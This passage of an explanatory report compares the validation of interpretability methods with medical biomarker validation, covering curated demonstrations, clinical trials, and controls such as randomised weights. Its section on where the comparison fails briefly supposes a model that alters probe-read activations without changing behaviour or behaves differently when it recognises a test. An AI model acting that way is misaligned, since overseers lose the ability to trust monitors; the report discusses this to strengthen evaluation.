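# What counts as evidence that interpretability methods are practically useful

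## What interpretability methods are, and why a demonstration is not enough

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers design the procedure by which a model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up with. Nobody can read those rules directly from the model's billions of internal numbers, so researchers have built tools to study how models work inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces this effort back to Geoffrey Hinton's work on small networks in 1986. Its modern form began around 2014, when researchers started to visualize what the parts of an image classifier respond to, and it has since spread to language models.

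Many of these tools give striking results in published examples, but people may still not do real tasks any better with them. Medicine has long faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, which it validates in stages, starting with whether the readings are repeatable and ending with whether patients do better.

### What the methods take in and give out

A language model takes in text and produces text, but in between it processes the words as long lists of numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. The model recomputes these lists at each layer, or stage of processing. The list at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation. When a model processes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", an activation at "Dallas" may hold several thousand numbers, and usually no single one of them stands for "Texas".

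A white-box method needs access to a model's internals, meaning its activations or its weights (the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards). A black-box method needs only inputs and outputs. The simplest is to ask the model questions and read its replies. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that most interpretability methods are white-box, so outsiders can apply them only to models whose weights the developer has released.

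*Input attribution* scores each part of a single input by how much it mattered to the model's output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a typical case in which a heatmap over a photograph of a cat is bright at the ears, and a viewer concludes that the network recognised the cat by its ears.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. They might collect a thousand requests that people have marked as harmful or harmless, record the model's activation for each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score new requests for harmful intent.

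A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which has many more features than the activation has numbers. Nobody specifies the features in advance. A person or another model labels each one afterwards, based on the passages where it is most active. For example, the activation at "Dallas" might become "Texas" plus "large city" plus "place name".

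*Steering* alters a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. To get politer replies, researchers might take the average activation over polite text, subtract the average over curt text, and add the difference at every word. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which steering worked on some inputs and failed, or had unwanted effects, on others.

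*Circuit analysis* aims to recover the steps between input and output. One common technique, activation patching, compares two runs of the model: one on the original prompt and one on an altered prompt, with "Oakland", say, in place of "Dallas". Researchers repeat the altered run but restore a single component *k* to its value from the original run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score, which in words is:

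Δ(*k*) = *F*(altered run with *k* restored) − *F*(altered run)

Here *F* measures how strongly the model favours the original answer, "Austin". A large Δ suggests that *k* helps to produce it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a more elaborate technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute model out of 30 million features and drew a graph of which features influenced which. For the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

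The newest methods describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activation and a question about it, such as what the user does for a living, and answers in text. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation into a short description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Their NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

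In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and grabs it. The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to mention a mouse and steered the model with the difference, which worked about half the time. The training target doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some contain falsehoods, such as the name of a king the text never mentions.

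### Different jobs need different evidence

People can use these methods for different purposes. Lee and colleagues distinguish between repairing a known fault, detecting faulty reasoning behind an acceptable answer, and predicting failures that have not yet happened. Orgad and colleagues sort uses by who acts on the result, including developers, clinicians and regulators. For judging evidence, it helps to distinguish five purposes.

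| Job | Example | A result that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | Flag requests with harmful intent | Few misses and few false alarms on new requests |
| Finding an unknown problem | Search a new model for faults that nobody has named | Investigators find real faults that they would otherwise miss |
| Explaining an incident | Work out why a model answered an English prompt in Russian | A cause that independent evidence confirms |
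| Changing behaviour | Stop a model from refusing harmless requests | The change holds on varied inputs and other abilities stay intact |
| Supporting a person's decision | Help a radiologist judge an automated diagnosis | The radiologist decides better with the explanation than without it |

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at another. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev built a system much like an NLA, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes were better than the system at classifying the same activations. A description can contain enough detail for the other half of the system to match it to the right activation and still omit the property a user wants to know about. Chalnev similarly concluded that the high score mostly confirmed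 that the two halves worked together.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on models concealing a secret word and recovered the word from most of them. It also tested whether NLAs could detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. On that task, NLAs beat a black-box baseline but did worse than the best existing methods. An auditor who chose NLAs to look for misalignment because of the secret-word result would have missed better tools.

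An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the common mismatches between what a study measures and what it claims. The mismatch hardly matters for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. But an engineer who edits the same activations to change the model's behaviour could waste a lot of work if the model doesn't use the information.

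### Why a curated demonstration persuades too easily

A curated demonstration is a worked example that researchers publish because it came out well. Lindsey and colleagues report, with unusual frankness, that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and existence proofs. As an existence proof, the swap from Texas to California is good evidence that this model, on this prompt, passes through a step that represents the state.

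They also argue that such case studies are ultimately the best way to judge a method, just as discoveries are the test of a microscope. That is reasonable for someone who wants to discover mechanisms and can choose prompts on which the method works. An engineer who has to explain an incident cannot choose the prompt, and on these figures should expect a satisfying graph about one time in four, provided the incident resembles the prompts that the researchers tried.

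Without a success rate of this sort, a reader can infer very little. Suppose a method works on 5% of tasks and its developers try it on sixty. They should expect three successes (0.05 × 60 = 3), which is enough to illustrate a paper. If the tasks are independent, they have about a 58% chance of getting at least three. A method that works on 80% of tasks would almost certainly produce at least three as well. Three hand-picked successes are therefore less than twice as likely with the good method as with the poor one (1 / 0.58 ≈ 1.7).

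Now suppose that the developers draw three tasks at random and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. The probability of three successes would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 with the good method and 0.05³ = 0.000125 with the poor one, a ratio of about 4,000 to one. The paper could show the same three pictures whether or not the tasks were chosen this way.

In the example with sixty tasks, the other fifty-seven results go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects counts from other fields that give some idea of how many results can go missing this way. Of 152 standard psychology papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. Some of that difference may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier hypotheses, though it would be surprising if all of it did.

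In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) recorded the outcomes of all 141 hypotheses that an AI agent proposed and tested about the internal geometry of models of gene activity. Such complete records are rare. Of the 111 hypotheses that concerned a particular kind of structure, about 27 were positive, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest check. The summary of results includes seven strong positive findings, which would have made a persuasive paper on their own.

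A careful reader cannot tell from an example whether it was cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examined explanations of the form "with a higher income, you would have got the loan" and found that quality scores did not reveal which ones were hand-picked. The scores varied more between random seeds than between picked and unpicked explanations, and the picked ones often scored near the middle of the range. Researchers therefore have to address the problem earlier, when they choose their cases. Lan and colleagues recommend random or complete slices of the data, with the negative cases included.

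Most demonstrations also lack a comparison. A user with no access to Claude's internals could have asked it which state Dallas is in. The reply would not prove that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, so the graph does add something, but only a side-by-side test can show whether it adds anything a developer needs. Weak comparisons also mislead. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* includes a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

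That leaves the reader to judge by plausibility, which is a poor guide. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes plausible explanations from correct ones. If the heatmap for a picture of a cat highlights the sofa, the network may have relied on the sofa or the method may be at fault, and looking at the picture can't settle which. A heatmap that highlights the ears is open to the same doubt, but few viewers will question it because they would have looked at the ears themselves.

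Leavitt and Morcos warn that a vivid image can create a strong sense of understanding whether or not it is faithful. They borrow the example of a unit in an image network that responds most strongly to random static. A program that generates the "ideal" image for that unit may produce a plain grey square, and anyone who saw only the square would be wrong about what the unit responds to.

Evidence of this kind has been common. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced methods for explaining models. One in three relied on anecdotal examples alone, and one in five tested the method with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers included any human evaluation. That figure is much lower mainly because it covers all the literature returned by a database search,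 while the earlier review covered only method papers from selective venues.

### The complaint about practical effect

Interpretability researchers worry that much of their work has changed little outside the field. Orgad and colleagues, who propose a checklist for more practical research, cite a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This number is a rough indicator at best, because one strict reviewer was enough to flag a paper, and the lack of a flag doesn't show that a paper helped anyone. The share in the whole field could well be higher, since these papers were submitted to a workshop about practical use.

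Orgad and colleagues also cite an earlier citation analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to how they train, design or evaluate a model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to the sceptics that deep causal theories have always led to new techniques and products in the end, but also urges colleagues to work on problems that matter instead of toy ones. Orgad and colleagues judge a study said to have an immediate use by whether it led somebody to make a decision they would not have made otherwise, though they do not ask every study to have such a use.

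## How medicine validates a biomarker, stage by stage

A biomarker is a characteristic of the body that doctors or researchers measure as a sign of something else. Examples include blood pressure, the level of a protein in the blood and the outline of a tumour on a scan. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), distinguishes biomarkers from measures of "how an individual feels, functions, or survives". Patients care about those outcomes, so a doctor who acts on a biomarker relies on a link between the reading and the outcome. An engineer who acts on a model's activations relies on a similar link.

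Medical researchers have divided the work of checking that link into stages. *Introduction to ACCE*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a scheme for genetic tests that covers analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications (ACCE). For cancer screening, *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) proposes five phases, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

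| Phase | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumour tissue with normal tissue | Which substances might serve as markers |
| 2 | Try a practical test, such as a blood test, on people with and without diagnosed cancer | How well the test separates the two groups |
| 3 | Test stored samples from people who later developed cancer | How long before diagnosis the marker rises |
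| 4 | Screen healthy people and investigate those who test positive | How many cancers and false alarms screening produces |
| 5 | Randomly assign people to screening or no screening | Whether screening prevents deaths |

Developers can skip a phase or return to an earlier one, but they usually need the results of one phase to design the next.

### Why every claim has a context of use

A biomarker can be good for one purpose and bad for another. HDL cholesterol helps estimate a person's risk of heart disease, but *Qualification to regulators is what validation means to scientists* points out that it is a poor guide to whether a treatment is working. Regulators therefore ask developers to state a context of use before collecting evidence. In FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a draft guide for companies that want to use a biomarker in drug trials, this statement covers the type of biomarker,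 the decision it will inform, the stage of development and the population. ACCE likewise asks seven questions about the disorder and the setting before any about accuracy.

A biomarker's context of use also determines how much evidence is enough. The Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016; summarised in a 2017 journal article by Leptak and colleagues) starts with the need for a biomarker and its context of use. Developers then weigh the biomarker's benefit against the harm it could do if it were wrong.

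The Biomarkers Consortium asks for more evidence when a mistake about a biomarker would do more harm. If researchers use a biomarker only to balance the two arms of a drug trial and it turns out to be uninformative, they have wasted the cost of the test. If they use it to choose who enters the trial, a bad biomarker could make the trial fail. If they use it in place of patients' survival as the measure of success, a mistake could put a useless drug on the market. The Consortium would accept less evidence where patients have a fatal disease and no treatment.

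The FDA sets no general threshold for how strongly a biomarker must correlate with the outcome, but it suggests that developers with little data start with a narrow use, such as choosing a dose, and apply for a broader one later. Some companies want the agency to go further. In Pink Sheet's *Tiered risk based approach could increase US FDA biomarker qualification utility*, Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen complains that qualification is still a "single, end-stage decision", and a white paper proposes separate tiers of approval.

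The same reasoning applies to a probe for harmful intent. A researcher who uses the probe to choose which conversations to read first loses a little time when it is wrong, but a company that uses it to close accounts automatically can cut off innocent customers, so the company should want much better evidence.

### Analytical validity

At this stage, researchers check whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure and does so repeatably. In the basic study, they divide one sample among several laboratories, have each one measure it more than once, and compare the readings. They also run samples known to contain the substance and samples known to lack it. The ACCE questions include how often the test gives no usable result and how many kinds of specimen the laboratory has tried.

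A blood pressure reading depends on whether the patient is lying down or standing and whether it is taken at home or in a clinic, so one reading may not be enough to diagnose hypertension. The FDA therefore counts the material, the measurement procedure, and the rules for interpreting the measurement as parts of a test, and developers have to validate all three. The agency also warns that validating a test's technical performance does not show that the test is useful.

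Faulty rules for interpretation led to a scandal at Duke University. In 2006 a group there reported that patterns of gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work against a patient's tumour. Duke soon began three clinical trials in which doctors used these genomic signatures to choose treatments.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the predictions from the published data. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they described simple data-handling errors. Some gene lists had shifted by one row, so the papers named different genes from the ones the software had used. In some of the data, the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were swapped. A doctor who followed a signature based on the mislabelled data might have given a patient the drug least likely to help.

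Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review, and ended them in 2010. Around a hundred patients had enrolled by then. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that a member of the group had committed research misconduct.

The instruments that measured gene activity may have worked, but the calculations that turned their output into advice were faulty. The group's published accuracy figures came from the same calculations, so they couldn't expose the problem. An independent team with the data and the code could have found it before the first patient enrolled. The case is especially relevant to interpretability researchers because their methods consist almost entirely of calculations.

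### Clinical validity

A test can measure a protein accurately even if the protein has nothing to do with the disease. To establish clinical validity, researchers check whether the test result tracks the disease in the kind of people who will take the test. They give the same people the test and an independent reference diagnosis, then calculate the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is.

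The most common mistake is to study the wrong people. Patients who already have a diagnosis are easy to recruit, but their cancers are often larger than the ones a screening programme needs to find. Pepe and colleagues give the example of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. They used blood that a long-running trial had stored before some of the men developed the disease. With the threshold set so that 5% of healthy men would test positive, PSA identified about 80% of the cancers at diagnosis, about 60% two years before diagnosis, and only 40% four years before. A study of diagnosed patients alone would have produced only the 80% figure.

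The choice of healthy people matters as well. Surgical clinic patients who turned out not to have cancer are convenient to recruit, but a doctor sent each of them there for some reason. Blood donors also differ from the general population. A test might look worse or better in either group than it would in a screening programme.

Researchers who examine thousands of genes in a few dozen patients will find some that separate the sick from the healthy by luck. Pepe and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on new specimens and setting the minimum acceptable accuracy before looking at the data. The FDA prefers studies designed in advance to test the link between biomarker and outcome, and has more confidence in results that an independent source confirms.

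The two kinds of validity depend on each other. Researchers need a reliable test before they can choose the cutoff that separates positive from negative results, but they need the cutoff before they can finish validating the test, so in practice they alternate between the two.

### Utility

At the utility stage, researchers ask whether people do better because of the test. Training slides from ORISE, a US institute for science education, list three questions: whether testing changes what doctors do, whether it improves patients' health, and how its benefits compare with its risks. A test can easily change what doctors do without making anyone healthier. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines clinical utility more loosely, so a test can also qualify by providing useful information about a disease. That definition is too weak for this report because almost any accurate test would meet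 it.

Pepe and colleagues list several reasons why a test that finds cancer early might not help:

- Doctors may have no effective treatment for the tumours it finds.
- People may not turn up for screening or follow-up.
- The costs and harms of investigating false alarms may outweigh the benefit.
- The test may find cancers that would never have caused trouble.

None of these is a fault in the test's accuracy, so a more careful accuracy study would not reveal them. Researchers need a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the test, so that the two groups are otherwise alike.

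#### A test that found cancer earlier and saved no clear number of lives

*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj et al., 2021) reported the results of UKCTOCS, the largest trial of screening for ovarian cancer. The case for screening had looked strong because more than 90% of women diagnosed at stage I survive at least five years, compared with only 13% of those diagnosed at stage IV.

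Between 2001 and 2005, the researchers randomly assigned 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 to one of three groups. A quarter had a yearly blood test for the protein CA125. A computer program checked for rises above each woman's usual level, and women with suspicious results then had an ultrasound scan. Another quarter had only a yearly ultrasound scan, and half had no screening. The researchers followed the women for a median of more than 16 years.

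The rate of stage I cancer was 47.2% higher in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, and the rate of stage IV cancer was 24.5% lower. But about 0.6% of the women in each group died of the disease (296 of 50,625 in the blood-test group and 619 of 101,314 in the unscreened group), and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.58). Ultrasound alone did not change the stage of the cancers or significantly change the number of deaths.

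The counts by stage help explain this result. Most deaths came from stage III cancers, and screening barely reduced the number of those cancers. If cancers in the blood-test group had been as deadly as cancers of the same stage in the unscreened group, there would have been about 283 deaths, against 309 in an unscreened group of equal size. Even on this optimistic assumption, a 47% rise in early diagnoses would have produced only an 8% fall in deaths.

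The actual fall was about half that. In the blood-test group, 14.8% of the women with stage I cancer died of it, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues think the cancers that screening caught earlier were probably intrinsically aggressive ones whose course the available treatments could not change. If so, the survival figures for stage I had been misleading because they came from women with milder cancers.

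The trial also shows the danger of stopping early. After about 11 years, the blood-test group had about 11% fewer deaths, and the gap seemed to be widening. The researchers kept following the women to see whether it would grow. In the data from 2015 onwards, the estimated death rate was 5% higher with screening than without it, though the uncertainty range included both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm.

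Pepe and colleagues calculate that researchers running a trial like this need to observe about 650 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths. At a death rate of 0.6%, that takes more than 100,000 people.

#### A test that changed treatment for the better

TAILORx, a trial that Sparano and colleagues reported in 2018, had a more positive result. It studied a score, calculated from the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour, that estimates the risk that the cancer will return. Many women with a common, hormone-sensitive form of early breast cancer were having chemotherapy after surgery, although doctors knew that most of them would gain nothing from it. The trial tested whether the score could identify women who could safely go without chemotherapy.

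The researchers enrolled 10,273 women. Those with very low scores had hormone therapy alone, and those with high scores also had chemotherapy. Doctors were unsure whether the 6,711 women with scores in the middle needed chemotherapy, so the researchers randomly assigned them to hormone therapy with or without it. After nine years, 83.3% of those who had hormone therapy alone were alive and free of invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy. Overall survival was 93.9% without chemotherapy and 93.8% with it. Women aged 50 or under with scores towards the top of the middle range seemed to benefit from chemotherapy, but most of the others could avoid months of unpleasant treatment without measurably worse outcomes.

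Unlike UKCTOCS, TAILORx randomised only the patients for whom the score might change the decision, so it could get a clear answer from far fewer people. About 99% of the women in UKCTOCS never developed ovarian cancer, so screening could not have saved them from it. But TAILORx alone doesn't show that women with high scores do need chemotherapy, so it doesn't prove the score is necessary. The case for the score also relies on earlier studies, which found a large benefit of chemotherapy in women with high scores.

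### When a surrogate measure misleads

Because deaths accumulate slowly, researchers often measure something quicker that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. This is called a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate measure. Blood pressure is one well-established surrogate. Regulators approve drugs for lowering it without waiting to count strokes, because many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure leads to fewer strokes.

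The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have more than ten extra heartbeats an hour are much more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress these beats, and it seemed plausible that this would save lives, but *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether it did. The researchers recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and gave them a drug to check that it suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked to receive either the drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in every randomized patient before the comparison began.

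After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one additional death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

Counting extra heartbeats was a valid way to identify patients at risk, but using the count to judge a treatment was disastrous. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group concludes that a surrogate must correlate with the outcome, but that correlation is not enough, because a treatment can also affect the outcome in ways the biomarker doesn't capture. To validate a surrogate, researchers normally need several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on patients.

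An interpretability researcher who lowers a model's score on a deception probe is like a doctor who has suppressed the extra beats. Even if the probe predicted deception very well in unaltered models, the researcher would still need to test whether the altered model deceives people less.

### Surveillance after release

A test that has passed every trial can still fail in ordinary use. Laboratories change their equipment and software, doctors offer the test to new kinds of patient, and treatments improve. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did much worse in use than its developer had reported. ACCE includes two questions about this, one on methods for long-term monitoring and one on guidelines for evaluating a programme's performance. It lists them under utility, but they need a different kind of study because the test is already in use and there may be no comparison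 group.

The main difficulty is finding the cancers that the test misses. Doctors investigate people who test positive, so they discover the false alarms, but they cannot operate on everyone who tests negative. Surveillance therefore requires a source of information that does not depend on the test. Menon and colleagues linked each participant's health-service number to national records of cancers and deaths. In the blood-test group, screening had found 212 cancers, and the records revealed another 41 in women whose last test, within the previous year, had been negative.

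Regulators sometimes use surveillance to make up for limited evidence. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and has required the company to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. This is sensible when people would die waiting for stronger evidence, provided that the company finishes the trial and the regulator acts on the result. An AI developer could make a similar case for deploying a promising monitor before anyone has proved its utility, but only if the developer measures the results after deployment.

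### The same stages for interpretability

All four stages have counterparts in work on AI models.

| Stage | Question for an interpretability method | Study that answers it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Are the readings repeatable, and do they depend on what the model has learned? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds, and on a network with random weights | A heatmap looks just as convincing on an untrained network |
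| Clinical validity | Does the reading track the property on inputs like those in use? | Compare readings with independent labels on new, realistic cases | A probe for harmful intent responds to rude words |
| Utility | Do people or systems make better decisions with the method than without it? | Randomly assign investigators or cases to have the method or the best alternative | Auditors find the same faults by talking to the model |
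| Surveillance | Does the method still work after release? | Check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations | A model update makes the probe's scores meaningless |

A context of use for the harmful-intent probe might be "to select English conversations with version 3 of this model for a human reviewer who decides whether to suspend the account." Evidence about another version, language or decision would count for less.

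The FDA also asks what other tools are available for the proposed use and what the new biomarker would add to them. By the same standard, a probe that detects 90% of harmful requests has little utility if a simple text filter detects the same 90%. The agency accepts case reports as a possible source of data but ranks them low, and it considers a study designed in advance to be the strongest evidence.

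Not every method has to go through all the stages. A biologist who compares tumour tissue with normal tissue in phase 1 is doing valuable work, and so is a researcher who discovers how a model stores the names of states. Problems start when someone uses evidence from one stage to support a claim that requires evidence from another.

### Where the comparison is weak

Medicine usually has some way to find out who was ill. In the ovarian trial, a committee of specialists read the medical notes, without knowing which women had been screened, and decided who had the disease and who had died of it. AI researchers have no equivalent committee to decide whether a model has a hidden goal. Medicine occasionally lacks a reliable reference too. Doctors detect kidney damage from drugs by measuring creatinine in the blood, which the FDA describes as neither highly sensitive nor highly specific, so a better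 biomarker will sometimes disagree with it. In such cases the FDA weighs all the available evidence together. Many of the properties that worry AI researchers normally lack a reliable reference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model, so that they know the right answer. But the planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, just as a diagnosed cancer is easier to detect than one that will cause symptoms in four years.

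A model can also change in response to measurement, whereas a tumour does not produce less CA125 because a laboratory tests for it. If developers train a model to get lower scores on a probe, the training may alter the activations that the probe reads without changing the model's behaviour. The same thing can happen more slowly if developers discard versions of a model that set off the probe and keep the others. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. After any of these changes, the probe's earlier accuracy would no longer be a reliable guide, so researchers would have to validate it again.

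Each new model is also a new population. Human bodies change so slowly that the ovarian cancer researchers could interpret CA125 in much the same way for a decade. A probe reads particular directions in one model's activations, and the next model may represent the same information along different ones. Developers then have to train a new probe, which is a new test. They can reuse the training method, but they have to try it on many models to know whether it is reliable. Testing one model on a thousand prompts is rather like taking a thousand blood samples from one patient, in that it gives a precise measurement of that model but very little information about others.

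Finally, some of the outcomes that matter most are too rare for a trial. Testing whether a monitor prevents a fifth of AI catastrophes would require waiting for 650 of them. Researchers will have to use surrogates, such as success at finding planted faults or preventing minor incidents. They will not be able to validate these as doctors validated blood pressure, by checking them repeatedly against the final outcome. At most, they can check them against failures that happen often enough to measure, and hope that the relationship holds for worse ones.

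### Where AI researchers have an advantage

In other respects, AI researchers have opportunities that medical researchers lack. Each woman in the ovarian trial either had screening or did not, and no one could observe what would have happened to her otherwise, which is why the researchers needed such large groups. Engineers can copy a model, run it on the same request with and without a monitor, and compare the results directly. They can also concentrate on the requests where the monitor changed the decision, as the TAILORx researchers did with patients, without having to guess in advance which ones those will be.

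Interpretability researchers can easily study repeatability, because they can rerun the model as often as they like. They can delete a component, restore it, or replace the trained weights with random ones to see whether a method's reading changes as it should. They can also give a model a known fault, whereas doctors may not give healthy volunteers cancer to evaluate a blood test. To find out what a monitor misses, they can examine a random sample of the conversations it passed as harmless, subject to users' privacy, which is much easier than operating on people who appear well to find out what a medical test missed.

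These advantages apply to the model, not to the people who use it. An auditor who has found a fault using an interpretability method cannot forget the fault and search again without the method. Studies of whether the method helps auditors therefore need to assign auditors at random to separate groups, and to include enough of them that a few unusually good ones do not determine the result.

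## Repeatability tests and controls: does the method measure the model at all?

Interpretability researchers test analytical validity with controls and repeated measurements. If a method explains an untrained network as readily as a trained one, or its explanation changes with the random seed or data sample, its output may reflect the input text or a random starting point rather than what the model has learned.

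### Randomising the weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis ran so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. A simple probe on the random network's activations still classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "superb". The probe learns this from the film reviews, so its accuracy doesn't show what BERT learned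 in training.

To check whether an explanation reflects what a model learned, researchers run the method on the trained model, replace the model's weights with random numbers, and run the method again on the same inputs. If it does, the explanation should change drastically or stop making sense. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with heatmaps for image classifiers, and some of the maps still looked plausible. A network with random weights can't recognise a cat, so if its heatmap still outlines one, the outline must come from the photograph.

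The control takes little enough compute to run many times. If a finding is stronger in the trained model than in each of 20 random networks, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on that block.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one set of copies, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they randomised everything except the trained word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. They also used the models from before training. As a further control,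 they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word.

They then trained SAEs on all the versions and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then used only that description to judge which highlighted words had activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores with noise were close to chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models.

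The features themselves differed: most of those in random networks responded to only one or a few words, even in deep layers, while features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words. A feature that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe and check, so it gets a high score even though it reveals nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient evidence, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that such scores also mix the quality of the written description with the quality of the feature.

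In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained some SAEs with the decoder fixed at random directions, some with a random encoder, and some whose decoder directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

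The third kind did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on four common measures: reconstructing the activations (0.79 against 0.85), having features that a language model could describe (0.87 against 0.90), picking out concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But these SAEs were only partly random, because training could turn their directions by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost at right angles.

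The SAEs with completely fixed decoders are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58) and at editing facts (about 0.6), so learned directions do seem to help with both. But fixed random directions matched learned ones at picking out concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. A dictionary of more than 70,000 features will contain some that happen to line up with almost any concept.

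Some measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained so that each output feature of a layer depends on only a few input features. These dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained models than in random ones, and the new method's improvement over ordinary SAEs was also larger in trained models. A method that detects learned computation should produce these results.

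### Giving a probe meaningless labels

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose that a probe has to identify whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, researchers give each distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. They train a second probe of the same design on these tags. Grammar is no help with them, so the probe has to memorise. Then:

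selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

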